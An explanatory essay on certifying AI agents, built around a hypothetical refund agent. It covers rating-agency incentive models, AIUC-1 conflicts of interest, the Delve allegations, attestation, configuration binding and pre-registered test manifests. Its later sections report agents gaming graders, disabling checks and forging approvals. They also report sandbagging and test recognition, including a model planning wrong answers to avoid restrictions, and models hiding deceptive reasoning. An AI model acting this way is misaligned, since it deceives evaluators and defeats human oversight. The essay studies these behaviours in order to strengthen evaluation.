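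The credit market evidence that the economists cite mostly fits the model. Ratings of mortgage-backed securities were least accurate at the peak of the housing boom. Corporate bond ratings got worse when a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor. Agencies treated large issuers more favourably, which matters because 12 banks and other arrangers brought in 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in a sample the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined.

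Honest mistakes could explain part of this. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress in 2008 that the firm's historical data and assumptions had led it to underestimate how bad things could get. An agency that relies on data from good years will be too optimistic in a boom even if nobody pressures it. Such mistakes don't explain the favourable treatment of large issuers as well.

The model also implies that paying rating agencies upfront is not enough. In 2008 the three main agencies agreed with New York's Attorney General, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay them upfront whatever the rating. This removes the reward for a false pass, but an issuer can still hide a bad rating, so Bolton and colleagues would also require agencies to publish every rating. An agency paid in advance may also do careless work, so somebody would have to check its methods.

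### When competition tells buyers more

Lizzeri (1999) comes close to the opposite conclusion in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, finding that a certifier without rivals reveals only whether quality is above some minimal standard, but that competition can lead to full disclosure.

The earlier market, in which agents' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and buyers pay the quality they expect, shows why. If buyers also assume that an agent without a certificate is worthless, a lone certifier can charge 1/2 and give the same certificate to every vendor that pays. All the vendors buy one, buyers pay the average quality of 1/2, and the certifier keeps all of it. Buyers learn nothing, even though the certifier could have measured every agent exactly. If some agents did more harm than good, the certifier would turn those away, and its certificate would show only that an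 agent is better than nothing.

If a rival offers to publish exact scores for a fee of 0.1, a vendor whose agent has quality 0.9 would keep 0.8 instead of nothing, so it switches. So does every other vendor whose agent has quality above 0.1. The first certifier is left with the worst agents and has to offer more information or a lower price.

The three models disagree because they make different assumptions about certifiers and buyers:

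| | Skreta and Veldkamp | Bolton and colleagues | Lizzeri |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the certifier reports | What it finds | What pays best | Whatever its rule, fixed in advance, requires |
| Can the vendor hide a bad result? | Yes | Yes | Only by not applying |
| Buyers | Some take ratings at face value | Some take ratings at face value | All draw correct conclusions |
| Effect of more certifiers | More results to choose from | Usually harmful | Can reveal everything |

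The most important difference is probably that the rule is fixed in advance. Bolton and colleagues point out that credit rating agencies don't commit to a rule in this way, and AI agent certification currently looks more like credit rating in this respect. The Cloud Security Alliance's registry, for example, doesn't list failures, so a vendor that fails can try again or go to another certifier without most buyers noticing. If certifiers had to publish failures too, supporters of competition would have a better case.

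When Lizzeri's lone certifier gives everyone the same certificate, nobody gains by bribing it for a better one. But *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes that certificates have to reveal something about quality to give producers a reason to invest in it. A vendor won't spend money on detecting forged approvals if its certificate looks the same either way. Once certificates distinguish good agents from bad ones, the vendor of a bad agent can gain from a corrupt certifier.

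### One company in several roles

Zeltser thinks the most consequential issue with AIUC-1 is that one company writes the standard, tests the agents, certifies them and sells the insurance. He credits the security researcher Zack Korman with arguing that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, Korman's argument applies regardless of how AIUC has structured its insurance business.

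AIUC has a reason to write a standard that most vendors can pass, because one that most fail would bring in few certificates and little insurance business. It has the same reason to pass the agents it tests. And because AIUC helps vendors close gaps before the test, a failure would also reflect badly on its own advice. Rating agencies used to sell similar advice before they rated an investment, and Bolton and colleagues report that the SEC has since banned them from consulting on their own ratings.

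Schellman, the first AIUC-1 auditor, says no conflict of interest affects its conclusions because it acts only as an independent assessor and not as a consultant. That addresses the conflict between advising and auditing, at least on Schellman's side. But the vendor still picks Schellman from a list and can pick another firm next year.

Critics tend to overlook that vendors can't shop for easier tests when one company runs them all. Under AIUC-1, a vendor can choose which auditor reviews its documents, but AIUC runs the adversarial tests for everybody. In Bolton and colleagues' model, a single tester is better than several if it is honest. The vendor can still leave AIUC-1 for another scheme.

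AIUC's founders count on the threat of insurance losses to keep them honest. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, co-founders Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani present the combination of standards, audits and insurance as a strength and call it "AI confidence infrastructure".

The strength of this incentive depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing and so has its own commercial interests, says AIUC's risk comes through commission and contingent commission on policies that a partner insurer carries. A contingent commission is typically a bonus that the seller of a policy receives if claims stay low.

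In the earlier example, the insurer charged €100,000 for a policy and paid €304,000 in claims, because the agent's certificate left out the two hard families. If AIUC had sold that policy for a 15% commission, with a further 5% if claims stayed low (both percentages are invented), the insurer would have lost €204,000 before paying the commission. AIUC would have earned €15,000 and missed a bonus of €5,000.

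The €5,000 test of the two missing families was a bargain for the insurer, but it would have cost AIUC as much as the bonus the test could save. A bad result might also have lost AIUC the €15,000.

This calculation leaves out future business. An insurer that keeps losing money on certified agents will demand harder tests or find another partner, so AIUC would still have a reason to be careful. But if Mindgard is right, that reason is mostly the risk of losing future business, which rating agencies also faced before 2008, and only to a small extent the direct loss that the founders describe.

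How a certifier is organised may also affect its risk of capture. *Intermediaries Revisited* (2011) argues that certifiers need comfortable profits to have enough reason to protect their reputations. It also finds that certifiers have historically limited the temptation to cut corners by organising as non-profits or member-owned mutuals. Financial certifiers have widely abandoned these forms, while the most successful certifiers of ethical consumer goods have widely adopted them. AIUC has venture investors, who will expect it to grow.

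### Whether a licence would help

Government licences are meant to discipline certifiers when concern for their reputation isn't enough. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that independent verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from politics. In a 2026 opinion piece, *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Keller Scholl calls the idea "attractively simple yet catastrophically flawed".

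Scholl's main example is again the rating agencies, which had government approval. If an analyst thought a package of loans didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency. An agency that refused to give undeserved top ratings would have lost business immediately. The penalty for giving them was about a decade away and too small to threaten an agency's survival. Scholl thinks licensed verifiers would face the same choice and do the minimum the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as possible.

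He finds the record of accounting firms only a little better. Arthur Andersen's clients deserted it after the collapse of Enron, the energy company whose accounts it had audited. But governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms, because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000. Lenders and shareholders bear much of the cost of bad accounts.

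Customers won't necessarily push for strict verifiers either. Someone who buys a building wants a strict fire code because their building could burn down. But most of the harm from an AI system could fall on people other than the company that buys it, so the company may see a lenient verifier as a sign that the vendor concentrates on features.

This argument is much stronger for some risks than for others. A shop pays for unauthorised refunds itself and notices them within weeks, so it would want a strict verifier, and a licensing authority could catch a lenient one quickly. The shop would care less about testing whether the agent refuses valid refunds. For rare disasters, where a lenient verifier can go ten years without a visible failure, Scholl's comparison with the rating agencies seems about right.

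Fathom's version also gives verifiers less power than Hadfield and Clark's original proposal did. According to Scholl, the private regulators in the original proposal could impose meaningful penalties on a developer, while Fathom's verifiers could only refuse certification, and would lose the client's fees by doing so.

The authority could stop vendors from shopping around by assigning verifiers at random. Scholl objects that this would also destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers develop better tests. That may be too pessimistic, since the authority could assign more vendors to the verifiers whose clients turn out to be safest. But it would need a reliable measure of safety, which is hard to get for the rare disasters that worry him most.

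### The Delve allegations

In March 2026 a former customer writing under the pseudonym "DeepDelver" accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of misleading hundreds of customers into believing that they complied with privacy and security rules. Delve had raised $32 million the year before at a valuation of about $300 million.

Blasting News' *Scandalo Delve* (2026) summarises allegations that Delve gave customers invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings and results of tests that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions and final reports before any independent review. Audit firms then allegedly approved the reports without checking them. A leaked spreadsheet of draft reports is said to show that 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports contained identical text, including the same grammatical errors, with only the customer's name, logo and signature changed. Blasting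 News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026) gives the figure as 493 out of 494.

Delve denies wrongdoing and called the allegations misleading, saying they contained many inaccuracies. It says that its platform collects information and makes it available to independent, licensed auditors, and that the auditors, not Delve, form their own opinions and issue the compliance reports. It also says that customers choose their auditor, and that what the accuser calls invented evidence consists of templates to help teams document their processes.

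Mondaq's commentary on an article about the affair in the magazine Inc. describes the situation as still unfolding and reports no official finding. It says that such practices are probably not the norm, but that nobody can tell how widespread they are.

The claim about identical text is weaker evidence than it first appears. Many companies use the same cloud services and similar security measures, so an honest auditor could reuse much of the wording. Identical conclusions would be harder to explain, and conclusions written before the review would be indefensible. A buyer who receives one vendor's report couldn't detect either problem, because that would require comparing many reports.

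SOC 2 covers a company's internal controls, not an AI agent's behavior, so the allegations, even if all true, don't show that anyone has invented test results for an agent. The affair is relevant because the companies that needed the reports also paid for them, and Delve's customers wanted them quickly. Mondaq warns that purchasing teams, too, may care more about how fast a vendor gets certified than about how rigorous the audit was.

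Cryptographic attestation could have made some of the alleged conduct harder, because a sealed processor signs records only of tests it has run. It can't establish whether a board meeting took place.

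## Whether an attested score describes the agent in use

Even if honest testers ran the refund agent through all ten families of requests and a sealed processor signed the score, the score may not describe the agent that a shop gets when it buys it. The agent may have scored well through a shortcut unrelated to handling refunds properly. The shop's copy may have a different model, prompt or set of tools. Or the agent may be more careful when it recognises a test.

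### Scores earned by shortcuts

In November 2025 Hamin and Edelman published figures on how often agents cheat in tests run by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They count a run as cheating, regardless of intent, if the agent exploits a gap between what the task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement.

Researchers used an AI tool to search old transcripts, the full records of what an agent did in each run, and found two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the agent gets hold of the answer, while in grader gaming it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the task.

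| Benchmark | What agents did | Runs that succeeded by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Looked up answers and walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Found newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

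Most of these rates are too low to affect a certificate, but an error of 4.8 percentage points would lower the refund agent's measured failure rate from 7.6% to 2.8%, well within the 5% limit.

It is easy to see how this could happen. Suppose the scoring script treats a refund as authorised if the order record contains a manager's approval, and the agent's tools let it edit order records. If the agent adds the approval itself in four out of ten unauthorised refunds, the script reports

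7.6% × 0.6 ≈ 4.6%

and the agent passes, with a valid signature from the sealed processor.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, report much higher rates. Their method, HackDetect, uses an AI judge to determine from a run's records whether the test left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether the grader gave credit for the result. They audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks and found evidence of open shortcuts and reward hacking in 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science and 66.7% of tasks on AutoLab. Where they could compare scores obtained with and without a shortcut, the shortcut added between 0.45 and 1.00 points, with 1 as full marks.

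These two benchmarks probably aren't typical of the fifteen, and HackDetect also counts behaviour that breaks no rule. In one AutoLab task, the agent had to find an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. It reproduced a published optimum with 60 comparisons and got full marks. A customer who needed a sorting network would be happy with that, but a tester wouldn't learn whether the agent could discover one. The rate of cheating therefore depends on what the score is supposed to show. The refund agent is a clearer case of cheating, because an agent that writes its own approvals would also cost a real shop money.

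### What transcripts add to a signature

A relying party that sees only a signed score can't tell whether the agent took a shortcut. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends sharing transcripts so that third parties can check. SWE-bench, for example, publishes the logs of runs submitted to its leaderboard. When users discovered that agents could get help from the git history, the record of past changes to the code, they used the old logs to assess how much this had affected the rankings. CAISI also learned from other testers' transcripts that, unlike them, it was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, a difference the benchmark's documentation hadn't made clear.

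If the sealed processor signs a hash of the transcripts along with the score, a later reader can use the attestation to confirm that the transcripts come from the runs behind the score and that nobody has removed unfavorable parts.

Vendors and testers have reason to object to sharing full transcripts, which can reveal secret tests and system prompts. CAISI suggests sharing a representative subset, or at least the test configuration and how the transcripts were reviewed. The subset is useful only if someone other than the vendor picks it.

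Reading thousands of transcripts is also a lot of work, so CAISI has several AI models review each one and combines their verdicts. It first set the models to flag too much, had people check the flags, and refined the instructions. The models became more reliable when they were also given the intended solution. They can still miss things, so a review that flags nothing doesn't prove that the agent earned every point legitimately.

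It is better to close the shortcut before the test, if possible. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits internet access in its cyber tests to software downloads and approved websites. On CVE-Bench, it tells agents that crashing the server without exploiting the specified flaw counts as a failure. An agent that is allowed to use the internet at work could look less capable under such restrictions. The refund agent's shortcut can be closed without this drawback by keeping approvals in a record that the agent can read but not edit, both in the test and in the shop.

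### When the running agent is a different one

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) treats two deployments of the same weights as one model even if they behave differently. A hash of the weights is therefore not enough to identify the agent that took the test.

| Change | Example | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The vendor moves to a cheaper model | Model version or hash of the weights |
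| Prompt | The vendor adds "avoid arguments with customers" | Hash of the system prompt |
| Tool | An update makes the order lookup return old data | Hash of the tool's code |
| Permission | The agent's refund limit rises from €100 to €1,000 | Signed list of permissions |

After any of these changes, the old score applies to a combination that is no longer in use. The new agent may be better, but nobody has tested it.

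The standard way to detect a change is to compare the agent's current configuration with the certifier's signed record of the approved configuration. Software outside the model does this while the agent is in service, and blocks the agent or raises an alarm if the two differ.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, tried this in a simulation of eight organisations whose agents handle student records. They tampered with agents in three ways and ran most attacks 75 times, using five models and five wordings, with three repetitions of each combination.

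| Attack | Stopped before the configuration check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replace a tool with a poisoned version | 81% | 100% |
| Alter the system prompt | 27% | 100% |

Without the check, an attack failed only when the model refused the harmful request. The swap to GPT-3.5 Turbo was never detected because that model did the job. This case should worry buyers of certified agents most, since a vendor that quietly switches to a cheaper model saves money and gives the customer no obvious sign of the change.

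The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the software refuses whenever two values differ and so was bound to catch these attacks. The check relies on what the agent's own host reports. Anyone who controls the host, including a dishonest vendor, could report the approved prompt and run another, which would be harder to catch. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this and suggest adding hardware attestation.

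The prototype also has smaller gaps. It identifies a tool by its module and function names, so it would probably miss a change inside the function. It also checks only the first agent that receives a request, not any agents that agent passes the work to.

A matching configuration does not protect an agent from what customers send it. Nguyen and Husain's experiment included prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Their full system stopped 52% of these attacks, compared with 51% with no defences. A forged approval in a customer's message is a similar problem, because it also leaves the configuration unchanged. The same experiment shows why a score is no longer valid after a change of model. Two of the five models never resisted the injection, while another resisted it 93% of the time.

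### Binding the tools

An agent can acquire new tools while it is running without any change to its program or keys. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, Zhou (2026) therefore puts a single hash of the whole tool list into the agent's certificate. The list gives each tool's name, version, permissions and code hash. Whenever the agent asks for access to something, the software recomputes the hash of the list and refuses the request if the hash has changed.

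Conversations and memories don't affect the hash, so the agent can remember a customer without losing its certificate. But if a fraudster plants a false memory, such as "this customer's refunds are pre-approved", the hash doesn't change either.

Zhou tested the system on a team of five research agents that made real calls to Claude models, and staged seven attacks. In one, an agent used a tool that was not on its list. In another, an agent ran a different Claude model from the one listed on its certificate. A third replaced a tool's code but kept its name. The other four were delegation without a valid certificate, too many levels of delegation, an altered log, and an agent that returned an attacker's text in place of its model's output. The system detected all seven attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 runs without attacks. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving software access to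 accounts, detected none of the attacks.

The comparison with OAuth is rather unfair, since OAuth was never meant to check which model or tools an agent has. Zhou also designed both the attacks and the defence, and each attack breaks a rule that the system enforces. The experiment shows a real gap in current practice but provides little evidence of how well the system would resist an inventive attacker.

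Other companies' tools are harder to bind. If the refund agent uses an outside payment service, the vendor can hash only the service's public description (name, version and interface), not its code, and the payment company can change the code behind that description at any time. The same goes for a model that another company hosts.

Zhou's fallback is replay, in which an auditor reruns the declared model on recorded inputs, with random sampling switched off, and compares the new output with the original. As with the 3 ÷ n rule for ordinary tests, each passed check lowers the limit on how often the agent could fail. At 99% confidence, 50 passed checks, drawn at random from the agent's real work, put that limit at about 9%, and 200 put it at about 2.3%.

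The same model often gives different answers to the same prompt. In Zhou's trials on nine models, two replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched at 98.7% of characters on average, but two from Kimi K2.5 matched at only 16.9%. Replies from different models matched at 11.4%. On this measure, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions average about 21% per comparison even at the best cut-off. An honest vendor whose model gives inconsistent answers would fail many checks. Zhou proposes combining several measures of similarity, which should help, but replay currently suits only models that give consistent answers.

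Zhou also hid backdoors in three open models by fine-tuning them, and replay with ten prompts detected the altered models 99% of the time. Their replies matched the originals' at only 5.7% of characters, a lower rate than between unrelated models in the other experiment. This suggests that the fine-tuning changed the models in easily detectable ways, and Zhou accepts that subtler substitutions may escape detection.

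### How often to retest

Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, would need about 520 certificate operations a year. Each operation takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so signing new configurations takes almost no time. But with quarterly retests, like those AIUC-1 uses, the agent would go through about 130 tool updates between tests.

If every change voided the score, the agent would be uncertified nearly all the time. Zhou allows a certificate to accept any minor update of a tool, which saves work but lets untested versions through. The certifier has to decide which changes matter, as Hsu and colleagues tried to do in their list of changes that void a profile. For the refund agent, a new way to pay out money should be tested immediately, but a new colour for the order screen could reasonably wait for the next test.

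### Certified one way and used another

Security certification has had this problem for decades. Common Criteria is an international scheme for testing products such as firewalls and routers, and more than thirty countries recognise its certificates. Patel (2026), who used to carry out these evaluations, describes in *SoK* how they go wrong. A certificate covers one version of a product in one "evaluated configuration", and there are several ways customers can fail to set up that configuration or later depart from it.

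Some customers never reach the certified configuration. The instructions are often in a separate supplement that administrators don't know exists, and steps may be missing or out of order. Even evaluators who had all the documents sometimes got so lost that they had to reset the device to factory settings. Other customers reach the configuration but lose it at the first restart because the instructions didn't explain how to save a setting. Still others change it later, for instance by enabling an old encryption method for one customer's equipment and leaving it on.

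When a manufacturer releases a security patch for a certified product, even careful customers must either install it and give up the certified version or keep running a product with a known flaw. A vendor would put its customers in the same position if it discovered a new trick with forged approvals and added a warning about it to the refund agent's prompt. The warning would probably make the agent safer, but it would void the score.

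Patel also objects that the certificate reduces everything the laboratory learned to one word, "certified". The laboratory knows which requirements it tested thoroughly and which it barely tested, but the certificate doesn't show the difference. For example, a network device is easy to test when it receives connections, because the evaluator controls the other end. Testing is harder when the device has to start the connection, so evaluators test that case less thoroughly. An agent's certificate could likewise rest on 500 scenarios about late returns and five about forged approvals.

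Patel makes no claim about how common these failures are, and the first-hand experience comes from one laboratory between 2019 and 2021. The study is therefore better evidence of how certificates stop matching products than of how often this happens. But most of the mechanisms should apply to agents too, probably more strongly because an agent's configuration can change every week.

Patel's preferred remedy is a command that makes the product report whether it is in its certified configuration. Some vendors already supply tools that do this. This should be fairly easy for an agent, because its prompt, tool list and permissions are files that software can hash.

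### Agents that recognise a test

An agent with a genuine score and an unchanged configuration can still behave differently in service if it can tell when someone is testing it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple game to show how much this matters.

A company runs a coding agent on 1,000 tests. If the agent never writes insecure code in the tests, the company uses it 10,000 times. There is a 50% chance that the agent is misaligned, which here means that its goal is to write insecure code in real use and it has no goals for what happens in tests.

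If a misaligned agent isn't strategic and misbehaves in a random 1% of cases, its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, so a pass is very reassuring.

Now suppose the agent is strategic and recognises every test, so it behaves well in all 1,000 and misbehaves afterwards. The company learns nothing from a pass, and the chance that the agent is misaligned is still 50%, as it would be after a million tests.

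Finally, suppose that the agent is strategic but can't tell tests from real use. It has to choose one probability p of misbehaving each time, and it gains only if it passes. It therefore maximises

(1 − p)^1000 × p × 10,000

which gives p = 1/1001. It passes about 37% of the time and then writes insecure code about ten times in 10,000 uses. After a pass, the company can lower its estimate that the agent is misaligned from 50% to about 27%. The tests catch most misaligned agents and force the others to misbehave rarely.

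The last result changes if the agent also gains a little from behaving well while in use. By the paper's formula, if well-behaved use is worth at least 1/1001 as much to the agent as misbehaviour, its best choice is never to misbehave.

Real agents will probably see only occasional clues about whether they are being tested. Kovařík and colleagues find that how well testing works depends on where those clues appear. If real use often contains something that tests never do, such as a customer with ten years of genuine orders, the agent's best plan may be to behave well until it sees such a sign, in which case more tests don't help. If the clues appear mainly in tests, the agent's best opportunity to misbehave is a situation without them. Some tests will also lack clues, so the company has a chance of catching it.

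An agent doesn't need a hidden goal for this to spoil a certificate. Suppose the refund agent makes unauthorised refunds in 7.6% of cases when it takes the customer for real, but in only 2% when it recognises a test, perhaps because its training rewarded extra care in situations that looked like tests. If it recognises a share r of the scenarios, the measured rate is

r × 2% + (1 − r) × 7.6%

and the agent passes once r exceeds about 46%.

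There is evidence that systems can adapt to tests without anyone intending it. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers measured replication during particular episodes in order to weed out fast replicators. The organisms evolved to replicate slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time. Language models can also reason about tests explicitly. Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment and planned to answer some questions wrong to stay below 50%. It then suspected that the real test was of its ethics and answered correctly.

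One transcript doesn't show how often this happens. Kovařík and colleagues described models' scores on benchmarks of situational awareness in 2025 as "non-trivial but also not particularly impressive" and expected them to rise. A figure for one model wouldn't apply to every agent built on it, because the simulated shop may be easier to recognize in one test than in another. The certifier would have to measure how often each agent recognizes that it is being tested, for each set of tests.

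An agent may suspect that it is in a test without saying so, so searching the transcripts for places where it mentions the possibility gives only a lower bound on how often it does. When OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning, the model learned to continue the behaviour while hiding the signs of it.

Testers can also make tests harder to recognize by building scenarios from real customer requests and keeping them out of public data, which models may have seen in training. Better models will help testers write convincing scenarios but will also be better at spotting fakes, and nobody knows which effect will be larger.

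A simpler check is for a shop to have someone compare a random sample of 200 live refund decisions with its policy. If the live requests have the same mix as the tests, an agent with a true unauthorised-refund rate of 2% should produce about four such refunds, and one with a rate of 7.6% about 15. If the mix differs, the shop has to compare each family separately. A large gap between the live and attested rates would show that the score doesn't describe the agent, whether the cause is a shortcut, a changed configuration or a recognised test. Like a government's checks on licensed regulators, this works only where failures are frequent and easy to judge.

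### What a buyer would need to compare

Zhao examines six common claims, including "The deployed agent is the one we documented." To settle this claim, records from actual runs must identify the model, the tool descriptions and each control, such as an approval step, and all of these must match the versions in force. A configuration file shows only what the agent could do. A NIST draft on AI documentation covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it doesn't yet give vendors a format for documenting a whole agent.

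For claims based on an evaluation, Zhao wants the exact object tested, the version of the testing tool, a rerun under fixed conditions, and a comparison with a trivial baseline. The baseline is very useful for the refund agent because a program that refuses every request makes no unauthorised refunds and would score better than every agent on the market. The certificate should therefore also include the rate at which the agent refuses valid claims.

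A certificate that let a shop check the match might contain the following:

| The certificate lists | The shop compares it with |
|---|---|
| Model version, and a hash of the weights if the vendor holds them | The version in the agent's run records |
| Hash of the system prompt | Hash of the prompt now in use |
| Tools and permissions, with a hash of each tool's code or a warning that the hash covers only its description | The running agent's tool list |
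| Required controls, such as human approval above €100 | Its own settings and approval log |
| The agent's memory at the start of each test | What the live agent remembers |
| Number of scenarios and failure rate for each family, and the rate of valid claims refused | Its own mix of requests |
| Who reviewed the transcripts, and how many runs they rejected | A sample of the transcripts |
| How often the agent showed signs of recognising a test | Failures in a sample of live refunds |
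| Changes that require a new test | The vendor's record of changes |

The second row is hard to apply in practice because most shops will add their own refund policy to the prompt, and its hash will then never match the certified one. The vendor could hash its own part of the prompt separately, and the certificate could state what shops may change and which variations the attester tested. The certificate would probably still cover a shop that allows returns for 60 days instead of 30, but it would not cover one that tells the agent to accept approvals by email.

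Patel doubts that purchasing departments would read a more detailed certificate. Software could make most of these comparisons for them and report a match or the item that differs. The shop would still have to consider the report's source, since a report from the vendor's own server is only the vendor's claim unless attested hardware backs it up.

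## Whether committing to tests in advance prevents selective testing

A shop can compare a certificate with the agent it bought, but not with unreported tests. The usual remedy is to publish the plan before testing, in a signed manifest from the attester listing every planned run and the rule for scoring it. For the refund agent, the manifest might list 1,000 runs, 100 from each of the ten families, and count every refund the shop's policy forbids as a failure, however small. If the vendor later reports 800 runs, anyone with the manifest can see that 200 are missing and which families they belong to. The vendor also can't start ignoring refunds under €10 after seeing the results.

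A vendor can hide bad results behind silence because buyers don't know which results exist. A manifest tells them.

### Enough evidence and all the evidence

*ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) separates two questions about a reported score. Sufficiency is whether someone can recompute the score from the records the tester kept. Coverage is whether those records include every run in the plan.

Their definition of sufficiency is precise. Let τ be everything that happened in a run, c(τ) the truth about the claim, and φ(τ) the part of the run that the records preserve. The records are sufficient if, for any two possible runs τ₁ and τ₂,

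φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) implies c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

If two runs leave the same records, a claim can be checked from those records only if it is true of both runs or false of both. Suppose the refund agent's log keeps the amount and the agent's reply but not the shop's own record of approvals. Refunds with genuine and forged approvals could then leave identical entries, so the log can't show which refunds were authorised, no matter who signs it.

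A perfect record of run 17 doesn't show whether run 18 took place, so checking that no runs are missing from the records requires a list of planned runs made before the results are known.

### From manifest to verdict

Zhu and Chang, who work for the company Blossom AI, built ClaimReceipt for simulated hotel sales between a buyer and a seller, some of them run by language models. It works as follows:

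1. The operator signs a manifest. It lists every combination of buyer and experimental condition, the number of repetitions, the rules for retrying a failed run, and the method of analysis with its thresholds. It also identifies the exact prompts, models and scoring code.
2. A public timestamping service records the manifest's hash, so the operator can't backdate it.
3. The operator issues a signed ticket for each planned run before the model starts.
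4. When a run ends, the operator signs a receipt for it, even if the buyer rejected the offer. Each receipt links to the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain.
5. Private details, such as the most a buyer would pay, go into an encrypted file for an auditor. The public receipt contains only a commitment to them.
6. A program called the verifier matches the receipts with the tickets and the manifest, recomputes the results and gives a verdict on each claim.

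The verdict can be Pass, Invalid or Inconclusive. Invalid means that the evidence contradicts a condition of the claim. In one experiment, for example, sellers with a guardrail made offers in a different format from sellers without one, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the guardrail. Inconclusive means that evidence is missing or too weak. Another experiment put the guardrail's effect at +37.6, but the verifier did not confirm it because the 95% interval, from −34.2 to 109.3, includes zero.

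### Old records and thirty new runs

Zhu and Chang first applied the verifier to 1,392 records from six earlier experiments. It agreed with all five verdicts they had reached by hand, though they acknowledge that five matches are weak evidence of accuracy. It also reproduced the 600 runs with scripted sellers from start to finish. For the other 792, it started from the recorded offers, because a language model may write something different when rerun.

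Zhu and Chang also defined 12 kinds of claim and checked which records could settle them. The full receipts settled all 12, as expected, since they were designed to. Neither transcripts with outcomes nor ordinary signed logs settled any, which suggests that signing a transcript would not be enough to prove such claims.

Zhu and Chang couldn't use the old records to test coverage, because they had to reconstruct the manifests after the runs. They ran 30 new simulated sales, once with and once without guardrails for each of 15 buyer profiles. The timestamping service confirmed the manifest five milliseconds before the first ticket. The buyers accepted 24 offers and rejected six, and the verifier passed the set as complete.

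Zhu and Chang then withheld the last receipt. The remaining 29 still formed an unbroken chain, so checking the chain alone would have found nothing wrong. The verifier found a ticket with no receipt, returned "inconclusive coverage", and did not approve even a plain description of the results. In a second trial, they withheld all the private files instead. The coverage check still passed, but the verifier could no longer confirm any of the economic results, as they had predicted in writing.

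The tickets and receipts added 0.021% to the model's running time and took up 9.9 kilobytes per run. For 1,000 refund scenarios, they would add less than half a second and about 10 megabytes, which is too little to justify leaving them out.

### What a complete record can still hide

In the trial, one operator held the keys for the manifest, the tickets and the receipts. Such an operator could repeat the whole experiment in private until it liked the results, and only then sign a manifest and start the official runs. The timestamp prevents backdating, but it doesn't prevent these private runs. Zhu and Chang want independent parties to hold the keys, but they haven't tested that arrangement.

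Whoever writes a manifest can also declare a biased set of tests, such as the eight easy families alone, and the coverage check will still pass. ClaimReceipt attaches a warning to every pass that the result applies only to registered runs, but a buyer would still have to notice that forged approvals aren't among the declared tests.

The rules also have to mean the same thing to everyone. If "unauthorised refund" has two possible readings, the vendor can pick one after seeing the results. Zhu and Chang asked a language model to read their specification and predict the verdict in 11 test cases, and it got three right. This was an informal second attempt, after the model ran out of space in the first, and one model's errors don't prove that people would struggle.

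Finally, a missing result needs a consequence. Suppose the refund agent makes 76 unauthorised refunds in 1,000 runs and the vendor withholds 30 of them, blaming a server fault. The remaining rate is

46 ÷ 970 ≈ 4.7%

and the agent would pass if the certifier simply ignored the gap. If the certifier counts every missing run as a failure, the rate is 7.6% again and the vendor has gained nothing. This is harsh on a vendor whose server really did crash. The manifest could therefore allow a repeat if the crash came before the agent took its first action, when nobody could yet know how the run would turn out.

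### Letting a lottery choose

One way to limit bias in the manifest is to select the tests at random. The attester first commits to a large pool of tests, and a public random number generated afterward determines which ones to run.

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes several precedents. Under RFC 3797, an internet engineering procedure, organisers publish a list of candidates for a committee and then use random inputs that they announced beforehand to select the members. Election auditors fix a list of ballots before they draw a sample to recount. NIST describes a similar use for its beacon, a service that publishes random numbers. The auditor publishes a statement S, waits for a later beacon value R, and starts the draw from

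Hash(S ‖ R)

where ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. If S is the hash of the refund agent's manifest, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the attester ran the right scenarios.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) requires the parties to fix the model, the evaluation rules and the method of drawing before a designated lottery takes place. If the vendor could choose the lottery afterwards, it could look at three and use whichever picked the easiest families. If it could still change the agent, it could add a warning about forged approvals only when that family came up. Randomness that the auditor generates privately is also inadequate, because outsiders can't recheck the selection. TRUCE, an earlier system for keeping test data secret, has this problem.

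Even a fair draw can miss the problem. Suppose the certifier draws five of the ten families. One hard family among the five is enough to fail the refund agent, since (4 × 2% + 30%) ÷ 5 is 7.6%, so the agent passes only if the draw misses both. Ignoring sampling error within families, which means treating the measured rates as exactly 2% and 30%, the chance of this is

C(8, 5) ÷ C(10, 5) = 56 ÷ 252 ≈ 22%.

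If the vendor gets three attempts with a fresh draw each time, and nobody logs the failed ones, the chance of at least one pass is

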